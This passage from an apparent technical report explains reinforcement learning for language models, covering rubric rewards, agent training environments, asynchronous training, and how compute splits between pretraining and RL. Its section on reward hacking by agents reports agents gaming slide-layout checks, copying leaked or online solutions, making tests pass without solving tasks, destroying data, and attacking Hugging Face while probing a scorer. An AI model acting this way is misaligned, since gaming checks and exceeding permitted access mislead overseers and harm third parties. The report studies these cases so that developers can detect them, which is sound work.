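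For longer answers, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. Suppose the online shop has to write to the customer who paid 120 instead of 80. The rubric might require the email to admit the error, offer a refund of 40, give a date for it, and avoid promises that the shop can't keep. An email that meets three of the four criteria gets a reward of 0.75.

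Partial credit also makes hard questions more useful for training. If no email in a group is perfect but some meet more criteria than others, their advantages are no longer all zero. Clay and colleagues tried a similar approach on one AIME 2025 problem, which involves counting the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. A judge model gave credit for any of five parts of the solution, rather than only for the final answer, 117. Across their experiments, they found a model could learn behaviour it had almost never produced before, provided the partial credit was frequent and accurate.

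That condition is hard to meet outside the laboratory. DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when training R1, but gave up because steps were hard to define and check, and the policy learned to exploit the model that judged them. Clay and colleagues had to write criteria for only one problem, whereas a commercial model trains on many thousands.

A judge model also brings back the risk that RLVR was meant to remove, which is that the model being trained learns to exploit its reward. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. A rubric narrows the judge's task and probably makes the judge harder to exploit, but it can still accept an email that only appears to meet a criterion.

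### Questions about images

RLVR works the same way when a question includes a picture. The model writes its reasoning as text, and only the answer is checked. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, o1 scored 78.2 percent and GPT-4o scored 69.1. On MathVista, which tests mathematics with charts and diagrams, o1 scored 73.9 and GPT-4o scored 63.8.

These gains of 9 and 10 points are much smaller than o1's gain on AIME, partly because GPT-4o already did well on both tests. Longer reasoning may also help less when the model misreads the image. If it misreads a bar in a chart, careful arithmetic won't correct the error, and a reward of zero doesn't show which step was wrong. OpenAI did not report how much of o1's reinforcement learning involved images, so some of the improvement may have come from training on text.

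Smaller models can fail to benefit. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to operate websites. It reports a null result from 18 runs with different learning rates, KL penalties, clipping limits and starting points, and links the failure to the learning rate. However, operating a website takes a series of actions, which makes it harder than answering a single question about a picture.

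## Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools

A mathematics question ends once the model answers it, but adding a feature to a program can take dozens of steps, and the result of each step affects what the model should do next. Developers call a model that uses tools over many steps an *agent*. They train agents with the same policy gradient, often in the form of GRPO, but each reward depends on many more decisions and each attempt takes much longer to run.

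### The parts of an environment

Suppose the online shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes. An environment for this task has five parts:

| Part | In the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A copy of the program's files without the feature |
| Tools | Commands to search, open and edit files and to run the program |
| Task | A request to let customers combine two discount codes |
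| Scoring rule | Tests that run after the model stops |
| Reset | Deleting the copy and making a fresh one |

In one rollout, the model searches the files for the word "discount" and opens the three that contain it. It changes the checkout function to accept several codes. Then it tries two codes worth 60 each on a price of 100, and the program returns a price of −20. The model sets the minimum price to zero, runs the program's tests and stops.

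The scoring program now runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the change, so passing it now indicates that the feature works. The second set passed before the change, so passing it again indicates that the model hasn't broken anything else. If both sets pass, the reward is 1.

The reset matters because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If the second attempt started with the first one's edits in place, its reward would partly reflect the first attempt's work.

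### Building environments

*GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a model with 744 billion weights, describes an automated way to build environments. The team collected problem reports from real software projects, each paired with the code change that resolved it. Their software worked out how to install each program and which tests the change had fixed. This produced over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

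The GLM-5 team also had language models write thousands of tasks for a command-line terminal. For web search, it linked facts from more than two million pages into chains and turned the chains into questions. It then discarded every question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, since such questions don't require a search.

Many companies buy environments instead. Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Most of the prices respondents reported were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though in rare cases a complex software engineering task cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. A good copy of a complex product such as the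 messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. These are rough figures from a secretive market, and some come from people who sell environments.

Running a model's attempts at a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the computing cost at $2,400 per task. It assumes that each task is used five times and that each use costs $480, for 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. With the 16 attempts per question that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, the total would be $600. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers pay for quality, but on either figure a faulty $200 task wastes at least three times its price in computing.

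A task also has to be hard for the model but not impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 percent of attempts before training. At 2 percent, a group of eight attempts has a 15 percent chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. The interviewees found it harder to maintain quality across thousands of tasks than to find experts to write them, partly because contractors may have a language model write the tasks.

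### One reward for thousands of steps

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the fix for negative prices gets as much credit as a pointless second look at a file. Averaging over many rollouts distinguishes the useful step from the useless one, but a long task can require a great many rollouts.

Suppose rollouts that open the right file first succeed 40 percent of the time, those that open the wrong one succeed 10 percent of the time, and the model chooses each file half the time. With eight rollouts, the measured gap between the two success rates has a standard error of about 0.29, nearly as large as the true gap of 0.3, so chance will often hide the difference. With 128 rollouts, the standard error is 0.07 and the difference is clear. Most choices in a rollout affect success much less than this one, so detecting their effects takes far more rollouts.

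*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained five copies of the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, each as an expert in one area, then merged their weights into a single model. The expert in using business software and similar tools trained on groups of 128 attempts per task. The search expert and the "knowledge work" expert, which produces files such as documents and tables, trained on groups of 32.

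The model should get credit only for what it wrote. A rollout also contains file contents, search results and error messages, and the training software leaves those tokens out of the loss. In the search expert's rollouts, the excluded tokens made up about 84 percent of the text.

Developers can make the reward more informative. The K2-Horizon team gave partial credit for incomplete work and subtracted a small penalty from rollouts with malformed or repeated tool calls. At first, 32 percent of the knowledge-work expert's rollouts contained an invalid call. That share fell to 0.1 percent, and almost all of the drop happened within 30 training steps. The reward after penalties rose by 21 points, while the score for the work itself rose by 11, so about half of the apparent gain came from cleaner tool calls.

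### Slow and uneven rollouts

If training waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, the slowest attempt determines the pace. Suppose 31 attempts take ten minutes each and one takes an hour, each on its own machine. On average, the machines are idle 81 percent of the time.

Developers therefore often train agents *asynchronously*. One group of machines generates rollouts continuously, while another updates the weights whenever enough rollouts have arrived and sends the new weights back. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on a software framework for training agents, reports that this was 2.4 times as fast in its experiments as waiting for each batch to finish.

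The disadvantage is that the policy has changed by the time it trains on a rollout. The K2-Horizon team corrects for this by giving each token $t$ the weight

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(t)},\ 2\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{then}}$ is the token's probability when the model wrote it and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is its probability under the current weights. If the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the current policy would write the token 1.5 times as often as the old one did, so the token counts 1.5 times. The limit of 2 prevents a few tokens from dominating the update. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the loss is then

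$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} \rho_t\, A_i \ln \pi_{\text{now}}(t)$$

where $T_i$ contains only the $|T_i|$ tokens that the model wrote in rollout $i$.

New weights often arrive while a rollout is still running. The K2-Horizon team pauses the rollout, loads the weights and then resumes from the same point, so one rollout may contain parts written by several versions of the model. The team discards a rollout if any part comes from a version more than five updates old. The GLM-5 team has a similar rule, and also ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much. Long rollouts are the most likely to become outdated, so these rules may shift training towards shorter tasks.

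Environments also crash for reasons unrelated to the model. Counting a crash as a failure would make the model less likely to repeat steps that may have been good, so *GLM-5* describes removing crashed attempts. If more than half of the attempts in a group remain, copies of them replace the removed ones. Otherwise the whole group is dropped.

### Errors that add up

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$. At 99 percent reliability per step, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9 percent, the chance is 90 percent. The number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693, so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks ten times as long. This is one reason small gains in reliability may produce large gains in the task lengths that the evaluation organisation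 METR calls "time horizons".

The formula ignores that agents can notice and correct their mistakes. If a model goes wrong at 1 percent of steps but corrects nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps do lasting damage, and it again finishes 100 steps 90 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning lets a model practice these corrections. The GLM-5 team also teaches them during SFT by keeping the mistakes in its example sessions but leaving them out of the loss, so the model learns from the correction without learning to imitate the mistake.

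Mistakes aren't really independent, though, because an agent that is stuck tends to stay stuck. When the K2-Horizon team tested its model on terminal tasks after mid-training, 12.9 percent of attempts contained a run of at least five turns in which the agent kept trying to interrupt or shut down a program, often one that only needed more time. After reinforcement learning, the agent rarely repeated exactly the same commands, but 11.6 percent of attempts still contained such a run.

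The share fell below 1 percent only after a later round of SFT on demonstrations in which the agent usually waited if nothing had changed on the screen. The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, which had not included this kind of terminal. Practice on other tasks had still taught the agent part of the right behaviour. About half of its repeated commands were waits after reinforcement learning, up from under 5 percent after mid-training.

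### Gains in two open models

*K2-Horizon* gives results for its experts both on their training tasks and on separate tests:

| Expert | Score on training tasks | Separate test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 69.3 → 80.3 | GDPval, professional tasks | 45.2 | 58.7 |
| Tool use | 47.3 → 53.0 | τ³-Banking, customer service | 11.0 | 24.0 |
| Search | 55.4 → 61.8 | BrowseComp, hard web searches | 59.2 | 62.5 |

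The search expert's training gain is doubtful. The averages leave out rollouts that ran out of context, whose share rose from 14 to 22 percent. If these count as failures, the score rises only from 47.6 to 47.9. Limited context is a problem for long searches in general. The GLM-5 team found that deleting all but the last five tool results raised its model's BrowseComp score from 55.3 to 62.0 without further training.

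GLM-5 scored 56.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 41.0 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. GLM-5 also has a new base model, so it is not known how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

The gains from each training stage are easier to separate in K2-Horizon. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the largest model scored 37.8 percent after mid-training, 46.1 after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2 after the final SFT. Most of the gain therefore came from imitation. The SFT used 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning. Two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, wrote most of the sessions it used. Copying stronger agents is an efficient way to catch up with them, but it can't explain how the strongest agents became strong.

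### Computer use and robots

In computer use, the model receives a screenshot or a structured description of the page and outputs clicks and typed text. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region, and a script can compare each result with a reference. The MOLT team reports that a computer-use agent trained stably from visual input. The copies are often poor. One researcher told Barber and Denain that most people quickly generate a buggy website with AI, which is useless for training. Barber and Denain nevertheless found that office work of this kind was one of the main areas of growth.

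Robots built on vision-language models receive camera images and an instruction, and they output movements instead of text. In principle, reinforcement learning works the same way, but the physical world is slow and hard to reset. One batch of K2-Horizon's agent training used 2,048 rollouts. A single robot would need 34 hours for that many one-minute attempts, and someone would have to put the objects back after each one. The backflipping robot that Christiano and colleagues trained avoided this problem because it existed only in a simulator. But simulators model friction and contact imperfectly, so a movement that works in one may fail on a real machine. Training on recordings of people controlling a robot avoids some of these problems, but it has the usual limits of imitation.

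### Domains that cannot be replayed

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave three conditions for practising a task this way (quoted in Willison, 2025). It must be possible to restart the task, attempt it many times, and score each attempt automatically. Much of the discussion about reinforcement learning concerns scoring, but Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that the ability to repeat a task, which he called "grindability", matters just as much.

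Patel's main example is computer use. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, yet he found that progress had been much slower than in coding. A developer can have a thousand agents work on the same missing feature in identical copies of a program, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel acknowledges other possible causes, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining and the length of video inputs, which take up about a million tokens per hour. He doesn't separate the effects of these causes, so the example illustrates his argument but doesn't prove it.

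The problem is worse for starting a business, arguing a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. In the example of the two files, even eight attempts were too few to show which choice was better, and an election provides only one. Patel concludes that models will need to learn much more from each experience.

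One reply is that models can build the simulators themselves. Patel accepts this for computer use, where he expects rapid progress once models can write faithful copies of applications. He points out that writing the copies is also good training for coding. There is already some evidence that models can build simulators, since language models wrote many of GLM-5's terminal tasks and checked that the tasks worked.

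The reply is weaker for elections. A programmer can check a copy of a checkout page against the original, but a simulated election needs a model of how millions of voters would respond to events that have never happened. The policy would learn to exploit errors in that model, much as it does with a reward model. A better hope for such domains may be that planning and persistence learned on replayable tasks carry over to them, which would make simulating an election unnecessary.

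### Reward hacking by agents

An agent with tools can hack its reward in more ways than a model that only writes an answer. It can search for the solution, read files that the developers forgot to remove, or change the tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving this takes many rounds of checking.

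Both open-model teams ran into the problem. When the GLM-5 team trained its model to design presentation slides, the model learned to satisfy the layout rules by cutting off overlong text and manipulating the spacing, so the team fixed the program that measured the slides. The K2-Horizon team gave its agents a GitHub access key and later discovered that the key also opened the team's private files, which contained solutions to the training tasks.

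The K2-Horizon team then measured how often the finished model cheated on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model had made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each passing attempt along with the reference solution and judged whether the agent had solved the task itself.

It flagged 24 of the 500 (4.8 percent), all from only 10 tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. In most of the flagged attempts, the agent had found an answer or a reference solution in the files it was given or on the internet. In one, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, found the official solution online and wrote "Jackpot!" Only two of the flagged attempts involved making the tests pass without solving the task.

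A rate of 4.8 percent hardly changes the model's overall score, but it could matter more in training, where every undetected hack earns a reward and becomes more likely. The rate is also uncertain, because the judge may have missed subtle hacks or flagged honest work. In addition, a benchmark with public solutions offers more opportunities to cheat than a private environment does.

Agents can also direct their efforts at the scoring itself. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

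## What more computing power buys in pretraining and in reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For years, researchers measured the returns to each stage separately and described them with different formulas. They have only recently started to measure the two together.

### Model size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the best-known formula for pretraining in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained according to it:

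$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

$L$ is the average next-token loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that remains even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name a novelist picks for a character. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. To find the constants, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit the formula to the results.

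Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses this estimate. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition to compute the output, another pair to pass the error back and a third pair to work out the change to the weights. By this estimate, pretraining Code World Model took about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

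The best balance between $N$ and $D$ follows from the formula. Take the invented values $E = 1.7$, $A = 400$, $B = 1{,}200$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1/3$, and suppose a developer can spend 64 times as much computation as before:

| Choice | Weights | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 billion | 27 billion | 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5 |
| Larger model only | 64 billion | 27 billion | 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.2 |
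| More text only | 1 billion | 1,728 billion | 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.2 |
| Both | 8 billion | 216 billion | 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1 |

Increasing both is best because neither term is left large. In this example, every 64-fold increase halves the part of the loss that training can remove, so another would lower the loss to 1.9. Each further increase would still reduce the loss, but by less than the one before.

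Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, which led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now use far more. The larger version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, and Code World Model on 250. This is likely because the rule accounts only for the compute used in training. A smaller model also needs less compute each time someone uses it, and less to run through millions of rollouts.

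The law predicts loss, but how much a lower loss benefits users is harder to determine. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that pretraining computation grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon retired it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came entirely from training after pretraining. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, which suggests that the pause was due more to the company's own difficulties than to a failure of the law.

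### A curve with a ceiling

Researchers usually measure the results of reinforcement learning as a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so its curve has to flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

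$R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, $C$ is the computation spent on it, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its total gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. ($A$ and $B$ have nothing to do with the constants of the same name in the pretraining law.)

With $R_0 = 0.2$, $A = 0.6$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ hours of work by one chip, the curve gives these pass rates:

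| Chip-hours | Pass rate if $B = 1$ | Pass rate if $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 90,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

For $B = 1$, tripling the computation from 10,000 hours adds ten percentage points, and tripling it again adds six. No amount of further computation can add more than another four.

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours for their experiments, most of them with an 8-billion-weight model. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics questions and tested it on another 1,000 from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. Their longest run took 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, so developers can forecast the result of a long run partway through. The researchers leave roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours out of the fit because including them makes it less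 stable.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of training questions. A larger Llama 4 model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-weight model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning computation.

### Higher ceilings and faster progress

Short experiments can favour the wrong recipe. Suppose a second recipe has a ceiling of 0.5 but reaches its midpoint after 3,000 hours, with the other values as before and $B = 1$. It leads the first recipe by 0.39 to 0.33 after 5,000 hours but trails it by 0.49 to 0.56 after 90,000 hours.

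Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches and shorter attempts did better early on but fell behind later. Raising the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed training at first but raised the performance ceiling. Larger batches also raised this ceiling.

The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights round numbers differently, so the same weights may give a token a probability of 0.010 in one and 0.012 in the other. The training algorithm then computes a ratio of 1.2 between the two probabilities, even though the weights haven't changed. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

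The other change was to the loss. Training with CISPO, which caps each token's weight as K2-Horizon's agent training does, had a considerably higher ceiling than training with DAPO's clipped loss.

Other choices mainly affected speed. Generating attempts continuously let training reach nearly the same ceiling sooner. Different ways of scaling the advantages performed about equally well.

The division into ceiling and speed is not entirely firm, however. The researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 hours. Most of these runs approached about the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss now mainly reduced speed, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77. Removing the precision fix made little difference, though the fix helped again on the larger Llama model. One explanation is that several of these changes prevent the same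 instabilities, so removing any one does little harm while the others remain.

A limit on attempt length during training can also teach a model to stop early, even when it later has room to continue. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes training with GRPO under a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt. On one set of hard questions, accuracy rose by 41.3 points within that limit but fell by 22.3 points at 64,000 tokens, because so many training attempts had run into the limit. Training on easier questions, which the model could finish in time, preserved its ability to use longer reasoning.

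Developers can also divide the same total computation in different ways. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, separates the computation used for generating attempts, updating the weights and judging the results. A larger model uses more computation per token, so the same total allows fewer attempts or updates. Some divisions hardly matter. For a fixed batch size, Khatri and colleagues got almost the same curves with 8 attempts per question as with 32.

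### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Neither law shows how best to split computing power between the two stages. To find out, researchers have to vary the amount used in each, which would cost far too much with leading models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, because small models can play it reasonably well and software can check every move.

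The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on games people had played on the chess website Lichess. Each move took four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check. The largest training runs used about 52 billion tokens.

For SFT, the researchers had a pretrained model propose several continuations of a position. They arranged these as a tree of moves and trained the models to write out the tree before choosing a move. This gave the models a chain of thought made of chess moves. They then trained the models on chess puzzles using reinforcement learning with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

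The researchers tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most, where 1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss gave the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest score. Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning better than the score just before it.

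Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster. Shen and colleagues combined both effects in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

The term $f(L)$ is the score that a model with pretraining loss $L$ reaches after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope $g$ is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation $C$. It depends on the number of weights $N$ and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens $T$. If $g$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds five percentage points. The formula has no ceiling on the score because most of the runs ended before their curves began to flatten.

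With a small total computing budget, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. Starting reinforcement learning early left more computation for it, but the model was too weak to benefit. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 percent in the 20-million-weight model. Using their formula, the researchers estimated a best share of about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights and 28 percent for one with 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the number given by the Chinchilla law.

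These shares are for solving a puzzle in a single attempt. When the measure was solving it at least once in 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little and sometimes made them slightly worse, and more pretraining was often a better use of computing power.

Changes in which moves the models preferred help to explain this. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles. The models learned to consider a wider range of moves without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

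To check the result outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-weight language model mostly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it, at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each version with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher final score, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size, it is better evidence that pretraining loss predicts the final score than for giving reinforcement learning any particular share of the computing power.

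The shares of 20 to 32 percent may not hold for much larger models. The biggest chess pretraining run took $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 1/150,000 of the $10^{25}$ that Ord gives for leading models. Chess is also unusually tidy, since the pretraining data and the puzzles come from the same game. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical study of a much simpler learning system, finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. The chess experiments may have covered only the rising part.

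### What developers spend

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, but DeepSeek is an exception. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model took 100,000 chip-hours, 3.75 percent of the time spent on pretraining. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning from o1 to o3, and about the same from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining.

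A month later, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads it as showing about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October 2025 he doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached that level, but thought they were probably close. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on the blog of the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model.

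| Model | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | OpenAI's paper |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% | DeepSeek's figures |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord's reading of an xAI chart |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Digital Applied's account of Cursor's disclosure |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the first two. The shares also depend on the size of the base model, since a company that starts from a small one can pass 100 percent with a modest amount of reinforcement learning. A share measured in chip-hours probably overstates the share in arithmetic operations, because a model generates its attempts one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

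### The price of the next tenfold increase

While reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training, developers could expand it at little extra cost. If it costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total cost by about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord argues that the returns don't justify such bills. His evidence comes mainly from the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more thinking time raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At half the slope, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the computation to match a hundredfold increase in thinking time. A later OpenAI graph, which continues to o3, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising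 from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

Earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time. By his rule, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in that compute remained, and that later progress would depend on letting models think longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

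Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 graphs, and Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training. If a better recipe also doubled the slope in OpenAI's graph, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by a given factor would improve performance as much as multiplying thinking time by the same factor.

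Epoch AI also expects the cost of longer reasoning to fall. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Ord's extrapolation to a millionfold increase is therefore best treated as a warning about one method from 2024, though his point about rising costs doesn't depend on the slope he extrapolated from.

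### One bit per attempt

Ord also has a theoretical reason to expect low returns. In information theory, a result carries more information the less predictable it was. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether an attempt passed or failed provides on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Seeing the right answer would provide $-\log_2 p$ bits, if the answer is a single token to which the model gave probability $p$.

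| Success rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

A pass-or-fail reward can carry at most one bit of information per attempt, and a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time gets only 0.08 bits. Patel adds, in a post on his Dwarkesh Podcast website, that low pass rates matter most. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same computation, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 gets very little information per attempt until the last of five such steps.

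Reinforcement learning provides much less information per token than pretraining when attempts are long. In his essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An attempt of 10,000 tokens with a single pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides at most 0.000001. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

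He notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from ordinary text. Partial credit can raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Some information is also more useful than the rest. For example, knowing whether a repair worked helps with the next repair, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, initially accepted this reasoning and was puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working so well. Models could improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps, far too few for pretraining to achieve anything. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he offers an explanation that he calls speculative. He suggests that pretraining provides many bits, but most concern the exact wording of text, while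 the single bit from a reward is "all signal" because it measures success at the task itself.

In the online shop example, a model can lower its next-token loss without getting the minus sign right, but the reward changes only if the repair works.

As his main evidence, Millidge says that a model improves less when it imitates its own successful attempts than when it is trained with policy gradient, even though the imitation loss covers every token. Since the text is the same, he concludes that the objective must explain the difference. But imitating successes leaves out the failed attempts, while policy gradient also makes the tokens in them less probable, which may account for part of its advantage.

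"All signal" also overstates how directly the model can use the bit, since one reward covers a whole attempt. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, avoided this problem by using search to find a better move at every turn, according to the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. Millidge concedes in a footnote that the signal may vary greatly between attempts.

He also accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information. It can make a small, precise change to a model that is already close to solving a task, but it could not teach a model language from scratch. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether an answer was correct, less than a megabyte. Code World Model's pretraining on 8 trillion tokens provided about 24 trillion bits, using Ord's figure of 3 bits per token. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold.

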